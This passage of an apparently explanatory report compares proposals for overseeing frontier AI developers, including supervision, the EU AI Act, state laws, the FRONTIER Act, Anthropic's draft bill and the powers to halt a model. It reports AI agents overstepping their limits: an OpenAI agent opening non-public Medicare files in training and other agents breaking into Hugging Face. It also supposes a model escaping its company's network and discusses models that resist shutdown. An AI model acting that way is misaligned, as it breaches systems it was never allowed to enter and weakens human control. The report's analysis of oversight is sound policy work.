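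The governor vetoed the bill that September. In the same month OpenAI released o1, a model that does better the longer it spends on a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. They also list questions that a regulator would have to answer before it could measure compute, such as whether to count calculations from failed training runs, calculations used to produce artificial training data, and all the later work of a model that goes on learning after its release.

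A developer may also update a model almost every week, so it is hard to say when a model is new and needs another test. Even an unchanged model can become more capable if somebody gives it more time to think or connects it to better software. A safety test from March may therefore understate what the same model can do in June. The cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have similarly warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years" (Australian Signals Directorate, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026). A regulator that revised its rules every year, as in the earlier example of five firms, might still be too slow.

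Measuring danger directly would be better than measuring compute, but researchers disagree about which signs of danger matter and how to detect them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) warns that dangerous capabilities can also arise unexpectedly. If a law applied only to models with a known dangerous trait, a developer could avoid it by not looking for that trait.

### No licence and no sale

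When Britain privatised its utilities, it could set licence conditions before investors bought the shares. If investors knew that a safety condition would cost a company £1 billion, they would pay £1 billion less for the shares, so taxpayers would bear the cost and the new owners would have no grievance. If the government imposed the same condition ten years after the sale, the owners would lose £1 billion they had counted on and would probably fight the condition.

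The American frontier developers were never state-owned, so no government had the chance to attach terms to their sale. People who bought Anthropic's shares in November may have expected some regulation and paid a little less as a result. Regulation stricter than they expected will cost them money, and they can call it governmental opportunism even if its only purpose is safety.

Governments can set terms when they license a private operator, as well as when they sell a public one. Most American reactors had private owners from the beginning, but the owners needed a licence before switching them on. The AI developers faced no such requirement when they were small, and they are now among the most valuable companies in the world.

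Governments can still bargain when a developer wants something from them, such as planning permission, a public contract or a change in the law. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted an exemption from Australian copyright law to train models on protected work, and that the government refused. The government could in principle have offered the exemption in return for safety conditions, but musicians and writers would then have lost some copyright protection for the sake of public safety. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the head of the country's recording industry association told a parliamentary hearing that artists would be "the roadkill" in such a deal.

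### An agent in the Medicare files

The same hearing dealt with an incident that shows how little a government may know about a developer's work. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). On 18 June the model, working as an agent (an AI system that carries out a many-step task by itself), opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

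Nobody noticed the Medicare incident at the time. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American technology company, and OpenAI began reviewing its earlier training runs. It found the incident in mid-August. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September in an email to a publicly available address.

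By then 84 days had passed. OpenAI didn't know what its model had done until about eight weeks in, and it then went about four more weeks without telling the government.

The prime minister's department began a review, and its *Terms of Reference* of 24 September covered whether existing laws were adequate. OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before the parliamentary committee on AI, so its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney for the hearing on 6 October.

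Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had since learned to give notice with partial information. Staff had seen the matter as technical and looked for technical people to tell rather than ministers. OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was voluntary for the time being.

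Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found nothing similar in Australia. The MPs and senators had no means of checking this claim, though it may well be true. OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of data and uses around 7,000 dedicated processors. It costs more than $500,000 a day, or over $180 million a year at that rate. Even a government that hired the country's best AI researchers would need the developer's records and a great deal of computing power to repeat the work.

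The NRC at least had inspectors inside Davis-Besse. Australia had nobody inside OpenAI, and the agent had opened the government's own files.

A duty to report could have shortened the four weeks in which OpenAI knew about the breach. Shortening the eight weeks before it found out would have required someone to make the company watch its agents more closely during training. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors them in real time, and the company told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. This is an improvement, but OpenAI chose it and could presumably drop it. Reporting duties also depend on a firm's honesty, as Japan's nuclear regulator found with TEPCO's tsunami estimate.

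The public still relies mostly on OpenAI's account of the breach. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review but did not release the findings, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI incidents. It remains unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law.

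### What a stock listing would have disclosed

OpenAI is privately held, so it largely decides whether to disclose its accounts, the size of its safety budget and the terms on which investors hold their shares. Kwon told the committee that improving alignment, which means getting models to do what people intend, now used a "low double-digit percentage" of OpenAI's computing power. Outsiders cannot easily tell what OpenAI counts as alignment or what the percentage was before.

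A stock market listing would oblige OpenAI to publish the kind of information that Anthropic now does, but it probably would not have forced the company to disclose the Medicare incident. The review of past training costs about $45 million a quarter, a third of one per cent of OpenAI's latest reported quarterly loss, which shareholders could reasonably ignore. The company would have to warn them if a breach looked likely to lose it a large market or lead to a ruinous lawsuit, but by then the harm might be serious.

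Listed companies also publish accounts for the whole business. Alphabet and Meta sell a lot of advertising and SpaceX launches rockets, so a reader can't always see what they spend on frontier AI. None of them has to show investors its training records or everything it tests internally. A regulator would need its own legal right to see them.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Laws that regulate how people use AI, rather than the models themselves, have problems too. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a 2025 Texas bill that took this approach could have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. Users also have little chance of spotting a fault that arose in training, and nobody outside OpenAI was using the model that opened the Medicare files.

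Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the White House, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would regulate the company rather than its models. A law might apply to any developer that spent more than a set amount, for example $1 billion, on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The companies at the frontier change much more slowly than their models, so lawmakers would have to revise the definition less often.

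They think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. What a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory does not usually make the pill more dangerous, so it makes sense to approve each drug. A bank can quickly make a safe product risky by running itself badly, so much of financial regulation applies to the bank itself. An AI developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems, and no test of a model would reveal either. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is very capable and the other knows something about making biological weapons.

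Under such a law, a developer might have to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in its models, released or not, and on how it had looked for them. It would also report major decisions between those regular reports. Lawyers would have no reason to argue about whether an updated model counts as new.

Companies might try to avoid regulation by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts have dealt with this trick in banking and labour law, and that it would be easy to spot in such a small industry. Dangerous abilities may also spread to firms that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good solution to this, but suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure. Based on Ball's estimate of how quickly costs fall, this spread could happen within a year or two of each advance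 at the frontier.

A law that covers the right companies can still require too little or too much of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how much a law should require, and their examples range from publishing basic facts to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

### Wills's case for supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Peter Wills favours overseeing these developers much as governments oversee banks. Supervision, as he describes it, combines a right to see a firm's private information with discretion over how to respond. Bank supervisors can read internal risk assessments, question employees at any level and look at a new product before customers do, all without opening a formal investigation. If they find a problem, they can give informal advice, require a change or start enforcement.

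For AI, the legislature would first forbid certain activities, such as training a model above some compute threshold, unless the developer accepted supervision. This would create the licence that is now missing. The threshold would have the faults that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, but a spending test could replace it. Supervisors might begin by sharing one developer's good safety practices with the rest. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes or, in an extreme case, revoke the licence.

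Wills thinks supervision suits AI because nobody yet knows which detailed rules would be worth having. It lets a government learn about the industry before writing rules, and it would also cover models that a firm uses only internally. A supervisor at OpenAI in the spring of 2026 could have asked how the company monitored agents with internet access. But the supervisor would have had to think of the question, and Davis-Besse shows that having inspectors on site isn't always enough.

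Bennett, too, thinks periodic inspections and standard reports can't keep up with such a complex, fast-moving industry. His essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues for regulators who study one company year-round and get to know it well, whether or not they work in its offices. He finds finance a more useful model than nuclear power.

In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts supervision only where the aim is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion and no other kind of regulation can achieve it. He warns that supervisors may act arbitrarily or become too deferential, especially when the firms can offer them much higher salaries. The supervisors' files would also attract spies.

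The history of older industries adds to these worries. Voters would struggle to see a supervisor's informal advice, just as they struggled to see British ministers' telephone calls to the nationalised boards. A supervisor who deals with one firm for a long time could strike the improper bargains in Martimort's model. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, an American president may also be able to decide how supervisors use their discretion. Publishing supervisors' instructions and reasons after a delay would help with all three problems, but it would slow supervision somewhat.

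Like other continuous oversight, supervision would raise oversight cost and lower intervention cost.

### Ball's case against a central regulator

Ball also wants oversight of frontier developers, but thinks a single government agency is the wrong body to provide it. He expects the developers to capture it to some extent, but worries at least as much about capture by other interest groups. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, which are among the best-organised interests in American politics. An agency with power over all frontier AI would give them one place to seek protection. They might, for example, ask it to require that a licensed professional check any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts in the open, and that an agency would let politicians avoid them.

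His practical objections are that governments are slow to adopt new technology and that Congress may not pay for the work even when both parties support it. The bureau that enforces American export limits on AI chips has bipartisan backing but has lacked money and relied on outdated computers. Developers may also refuse to share sensitive information with an agency that could use it against them.

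Ball would have the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and a developer that met a body's standards would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. This protection would give the state something to offer firms it never owned. The bodies would compete on cost and methods, and Ball includes safeguards to stop them from competing to be lenient.

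Some of Ball's objections apply more to particular agencies than to government in general. An AI regulator could charge developers fees, as the NRC does reactor owners, although Congress could still limit its spending. He notes that the British and American AI safety institutes have, by most accounts, hired capable experts. Private certifiers would have weaknesses too, because a developer that can choose its certifier has much the same power over it as Boeing had over the employees who checked its designs.

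The danger of a chokepoint is harder to dismiss, but it would be smaller if the legislature limited the agency to severe safety risks and gave it no say over who may practise law or medicine. Wills also wants a narrow mandate, and he and Ball both want oversight that follows the company and adapts quickly. They differ mainly on whether a developer may decline it. Ball's legal protection covers misuse by customers, and no customer was involved with the Medicare files, so a developer worried about that kind of accident would have little extra reason to sign up.

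## Who would regulate frontier AI developers, and with what powers

In the United States, frontier developers can still decline most oversight, because current law mainly requires them to publish documents and report accidents. Several proposals in Congress would require more of them.

An overseer's power depends on who appoints and dismisses it, who funds it, what it may inspect, who can halt a model, and what proof that requires. Access to models that a company uses only internally is especially important. OpenAI never released the model that opened the Medicare files, so an overseer that checked models only shortly before release would have missed it.

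### Laws and institutes that already exist

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act puts developers of general-purpose models under the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents from developers, test their models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. If a test raises serious and substantiated concern about a risk across the EU, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

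The AI Office is not an independent regulator, because its powers belong to the commissioners, who can decide a case themselves. But commissioners are not quite ministers, because the EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from national governments, and the European Parliament can dismiss all of them together by a two-thirds vote.

California's SB 53 relies on publicity. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's emergency services office reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, notes that the law also protects whistleblowers and lets the state fine companies that break their published commitments. The state's elected attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

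New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, imposes similar duties. A new office will oversee it within the Department of Financial Services, whose head the governor appoints with the state senate's consent. The department already charges banks and insurers for supervising them. Illinois' SB 315 resembles both laws, but according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the main difference is that it requires independent audits.

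Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern those who check AI systems rather than the companies that build them. SB 813 deals with state approval of private verification bodies, and AB 1405 deals with a state register of auditors. Such rules can make an auditor's report more credible, but the state needs another law to act on the report.

The UK AI Security Institute has no statutory powers. It is part of the government's science department, so ministers control it and taxpayers fund it. It tests new models, often before release, but only because the developers agree.

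| | Who chooses the overseer | Who pays | What it can see | Who can halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | EU budget | Documents, and models on the EU market | The Commission, within the EU market |
| California, SB 53 | Voters elect the attorney general | State budget | Published documents, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Nobody under this law |
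| New York, RAISE Act | The governor, with the state senate's consent | The state's financial regulator | Published documents and incident reports | Nobody under this law |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers | Taxpayers | Whatever developers agree to show | Nobody |

California's attorney general is the only overseer in the table whom voters elect directly, but SB 53 gives that office no power to stop a model.

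### What the developers have promised

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. No law enforces the accord, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's disapproval.

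Some developers have also promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September and that Sam Altman then did the same for OpenAI. Anthropic says it is giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

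An evaluator with that much access could see models in internal use, which most of the laws above cover only through the company's own summaries. Embedded evaluators are also more independent than the Boeing employees who checked aircraft for the aviation regulator, because the developer doesn't decide their promotions, although it invited them and can ask them to leave.

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action while that still helps. Embedded evaluators can help detect problems and challenge decisions, but even detection is uncertain. OpenAI's own engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 and didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

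One proposal is for developers to start by publishing who can halt a model and how much time they spend building systems compared with checking them. Later, a contract could give an outsider the authority to stop a model, and a law could make that authority permanent. A contract would be quicker to arrange than a law, but its parties could always agree to change it, and the public would not be one of them.

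### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. Scott Franklin, another sponsor, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models."

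The bill applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it places more duties on larger companies.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit |
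| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessment |

This combines a test of the model with a test of the company, so it keeps some of the faults that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe in compute thresholds. The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If dangerous abilities spread to smaller developers as quickly as Ball expects, only Congress could extend the rules to them.

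A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the evaluators. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, and the bill does not protect the official from dismissal. The president can dismiss the Secretary at any time. Fees from large developers would cover only the cost of the register. The rest of the Under Secretary's work would depend on money from Congress, which has left the bureau that enforces chip export limits short of funds.

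The government would get most of its information about the models from the evaluators. A very large developer would have to give its evaluator unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including for models it uses only internally. The evaluator would report to the government at least every six months, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time. Large developers would also send a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

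Evaluators would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for its expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. That judgement depends partly on values, and Tucker thinks a legislature should settle questions of values before it delegates power. The bill leaves this one to the Under Secretary's rules and a private evaluator's judgement.

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, notes that three of the four triggers for reporting require no harm, and interprets one of them, loss of control, to cover any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach within three days of discovering it, but it took about four weeks.

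The government's power to halt a model is much narrower than its power to get information about one. It can halt a model only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Medicare breach fell far below those thresholds. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of licensed evaluation and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

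A developer that defied an emergency order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so a company of that size could pay the maximum penalty with about 5% of its revenue and keep defying the order. The criminal penalty would be much harder to ignore, because anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

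### Anthropic's draft bill

In October *Politico* reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes thresholds much like the FRONTIER Act's: more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

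Developers would hire evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, and could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, developers would also have to protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the department.

Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal body could suspend one. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group, objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

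Hashim also criticises the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves and for giving Commerce no power to set standards for them. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to block a model than it is now. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

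Anthropic had asked for more in June. Quartz (2026) reported that it wanted the government to have legal authority to block or delay deployments that posed catastrophic risks. The company said in its policy paper that without a strong federal law, "states should retain full authority to legislate" (Anthropic, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the October draft reflected the June proposals and would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments." After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the draft's language on state laws was too imprecise and said the company would revise it.

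Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which seems fair. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making itself hard to stop. It also has some reason to fear an official who can halt a model by acting alone, since the Trump administration barred it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its best models in June. A judge would protect developers against political orders. But the draft would also stop the states and every other federal agency from acting on these grounds, so no public body could act if the court was slow or unconvinced.

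### A standards body on the brokers' model

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) explains how the body Hassabis proposed might work. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to go through it before deploying a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House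 was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

A single specialist body could keep the experts that a government department struggles to hire, and it would get to know each developer well. But the proposal left much undecided, including exactly how to fund the body and whether developers could limit its access. A review before release would also miss any model that a company never meant to release.

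Nguyen and colleagues raise two further problems that stockbroking doesn't have. A body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous to publish. It would also have to work without a settled science of testing. They propose that it certify a company's processes and continuing monitoring instead of a single model at a single point in time, and that it state openly that its early results are provisional.

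### A federal agency and other proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until the government set up an agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

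The Sanders-Casar bill would reverse the usual burden by stopping development until Congress creates a regulator, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let development continue unless an official finds an imminent catastrophe. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, developers who want to continue would have a strong reason to support creating a regulator, though they might also want it to be as lenient as possible.

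What the bill would ban depends largely on its definition of superintelligence, which includes the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have had the second ability already, so the ban would cover existing models if the definition required only one of these abilities.

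Crowell & Moring also describe Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophes. This would give a minister direct control, although a working shutdown mechanism would be useful under any of these designs. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in November, has proposed an independent AI safety agency.

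OpenAI also published a framework. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the framework would write the state laws into federal law, stop states from adding to them, and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models. That centre is part of the Commerce Department, so the testers would again work for a member of the president's cabinet.

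### One finding under four designs

An invented case shows how these designs differ. Suppose an evaluator at a very large American developer finishes an assessment on a Monday. The evaluator has found that a new model, which only the company's researchers use, has learned to escape the company's network and could soon shut down a regional power grid, causing well over $1 billion in damage.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must tell the Commerce Secretary by Thursday. The Secretary can suspend the model that day on a preliminary judgement, and the order takes effect on delivery. Normally the company would first get a chance to respond and fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time.

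The company then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. The first order ends after 45 days at most. To keep the model off longer, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed with a new finding.

The company cannot go to court until there is a final order, unless it has a constitutional objection. The court can then overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so a judge must usually let it stand even if they would have decided differently.

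However, the bill allows, but does not require, the Secretary to halt the model. If the Secretary does nothing, no other federal official, including the president, may restrict the model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must send Congress every order within three days, but the bill does not require the Secretary to report a refusal to act. State attorneys general who have signed up for referrals should learn of the evaluator's warning, but they could not suspend the model themselves. The public might learn as little about the Secretary's reasons for not acting as it first did about the NRC's reasons at Davis-Besse.

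Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator has the same 72 hours to report to Commerce. The department then has to prepare its own detailed case and persuade a judge who doesn't have to defer to either the department or the evaluator. This could take days or weeks, and the model keeps running in the meantime unless the company turns it off, which it may well do. If Commerce decides not to go to court, nobody else in the federal government can act on the warning.

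In the European Union, the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before release, and its preamble exempts many models that a company uses only for its own processes, so the Commission may have no power over this model. If the company sells a related model in Europe, the AI Office can examine that one. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Office to a concrete risk, but the evaluator has no duty to inform the panel or the Office. The Commission could have the European product withdrawn, but the internal model could keep running in an American data centre.

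Hassabis's standards body reviews models before release, but the company doesn't plan to release this one, so the body would probably hear of the danger only if the company or the evaluator chose to tell it. Even after its reviews became compulsory, its main threat would be to keep a model off the American market, which doesn't matter much to a company that isn't selling the model. The company would still make the decision, unless the government could use some other law.

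| | Who hears of the danger | Who can halt the model | On what proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary, within 72 hours | Commerce Secretary | A preliminary judgement at first, then a written finding |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department, within 72 hours | A federal judge | Commerce's own case, without deference |
| EU AI Act | Perhaps nobody | The Commission, for models on the EU market | Serious and substantiated concern |
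| Hassabis's body | Perhaps nobody | The company | Whatever convinces the company |

### A minister or a judge

The choice between the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft depends largely on how often an evaluator's alarms would be right. Suppose that when an alarm is right, the model has a 1% chance each day of causing a $10 billion accident, and that going to court takes 15 days longer than an order from the Secretary. Those 15 days add about a 14% chance of the accident, an expected loss of $1.4 billion. Suppose also that when an alarm is wrong, the Secretary's order costs the company and its users $0.9 billion, and that a judge would have refused the order.

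On these numbers, the Secretary's order is better than waiting for a court if more than about 39% of alarms are correct. If the accident would cost $100 billion, that threshold falls to about 6%. Waiting becomes harder to justify as the damage a model could do increases.

The calculation assumes that the Secretary acts on every alarm and for no other reason. But a Secretary might ignore a warning about a company the president likes, or exaggerate one about a company he dislikes. In the earlier example of the power company, making intervention moderately difficult prevented the worst political orders without preventing the useful ones. Having to persuade a judge makes both kinds of order harder to issue.

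A law could let the Secretary halt a model immediately for, say, ten days, but require a judge's approval to extend the halt. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a court ordinarily cannot review the Secretary's order for up to 45 days. A law could also let the evaluator go to the judge if the Secretary refused to act, so that one official could not suppress a warning.

### Paying the evaluators

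Most of these designs rely on private evaluators whom the developers pay. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it. An agency that gave low ratings could lose customers, and the arrangement damaged public trust when the crisis came.

An evaluator with five equally paying clients would lose a fifth of its income if it reported that one client's model was dangerous and that client left. Anthropic's draft forbids payments that depend on the result, as the FRONTIER Act does for its yearly audits, but the client can still hire a different evaluator the next year. If evaluators can also certify themselves, as in Anthropic's draft, Bullock expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price."

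The conflict of interest comes less from industry funding than from each developer's freedom to choose whom it pays. The NRC also depends on industry fees, but FirstEnergy could not have chosen a different nuclear regulator.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to control the conflict through licensing. Evaluators would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if it lost that independence. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if a model the evaluator had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the evaluator had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the whole market was still independent.

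This gives an evaluator a good reason to be strict, because it would lose every client if it lost its licence. But the threat works best for faults that are discovered, and a model could be dangerous for years without causing an accident. The bill also protects licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, except those over deaths and serious injuries that they cause by wilful misconduct. Few organisations might take the job without that protection, since a single accident could bankrupt them, but it leaves the loss of a licence as almost the only penalty for carelessness.

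Nguyen and colleagues propose that the people who define what counts as safe take no money from AI companies, that the companies be allowed to pay for shared testing equipment, and that institutions with a record of serving the public do the evaluations. Companies would commit their money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Evaluators would also need stable careers and rules on conflicts of interest, so that they did not use the job as a step toward working for a developer.

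The single body Hassabis proposes would stop developers from shopping around for an easy evaluator. But a handful of developers would provide all its money, and they could press for a smaller budget or a friendlier director. FINRA guards against this kind of pressure with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, although Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can develop conflicts of interest too.

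Government funding would avoid the conflict of interest that industry funding creates, but the politicians who set the budget may want the evaluator to treat particular companies leniently or harshly. A fixed levy on all large developers, with the regulator assigning an evaluator to each company, would address more of these problems than any of the proposals alone, because developers could neither choose their evaluator nor refuse to pay for it. The regulator would still have to be trustworthy, so the question of who controls it would remain.

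### How independent the overseers would be

None of the detailed proposals that Congress has would create an independent regulator. The FRONTIER Act would let a cabinet member decide whether to stop a model, under rules about evidence, deadlines and publication that British ministers never faced when they telephoned the nationalised boards. Final orders would be public, apart from redactions, so voters could see who had stopped a model and why. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would decide. The judge is independent of the president but can act only when the Commerce Department asks. Commerce would still have to oversee companies from year to year, because a judge doesn't do that.

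The Sanders-Casar agency might have commissioners with fixed terms, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss them if the agency wrote and enforced binding rules. A private standards body might be harder for a president to control, although its government supervisor would face the same pressure. The private body would also depend more on the industry, which makes regulatory capture more likely.

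The states have more freedom, because *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned the president's powers under the federal constitution. California's attorney general, like those of most other states, is elected and answers to voters, not the governor. The FRONTIER Act would let attorneys general who signed up receive reports and sue developers for penalties, which would add overseers whom the president cannot dismiss. But it would also stop the states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind this restriction targets.

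A single national rule would save developers from reporting the same incident in several formats, but it would also leave the country relying on the Commerce Department alone. Scott's argument for redundancy applies here, because a state regulator might notice or act on something that Commerce had overlooked or preferred to ignore.

### Congress since the November elections

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. As of September, it was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a December floor vote was possible.

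The bargaining changed after Democrats won both chambers in the elections on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a *Politico* report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also require more incident reports, as well as disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

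If the bill overrode only weaker state laws, the federal rules would become a minimum. California could then add protections if the Commerce Department did little, though developers would again face different rules in different states. Without Obernolte's support, the bill could lose Republican votes that it will probably need. The Democrats have 56 senators, four fewer than are usually needed to end debate, and President Trump could veto the bill if it passed. The bill also expires with the current Congress in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it hasn't passed by then.

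The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* attributes a separate Senate draft to the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Disagreements with Anthropic put that draft on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*, which summarises a report by the news outlet Punchbowl based on unnamed sources. The dispute was apparently about giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to have models blocked. If the report is right, a company that the law would regulate was able to delay it.

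In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety. Lau and colleagues expect it to help write bills and look into AI incidents as they happen. The caucus can inform Congress but cannot order a developer to do anything.

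## Direct government orders and public ownership of AI developers

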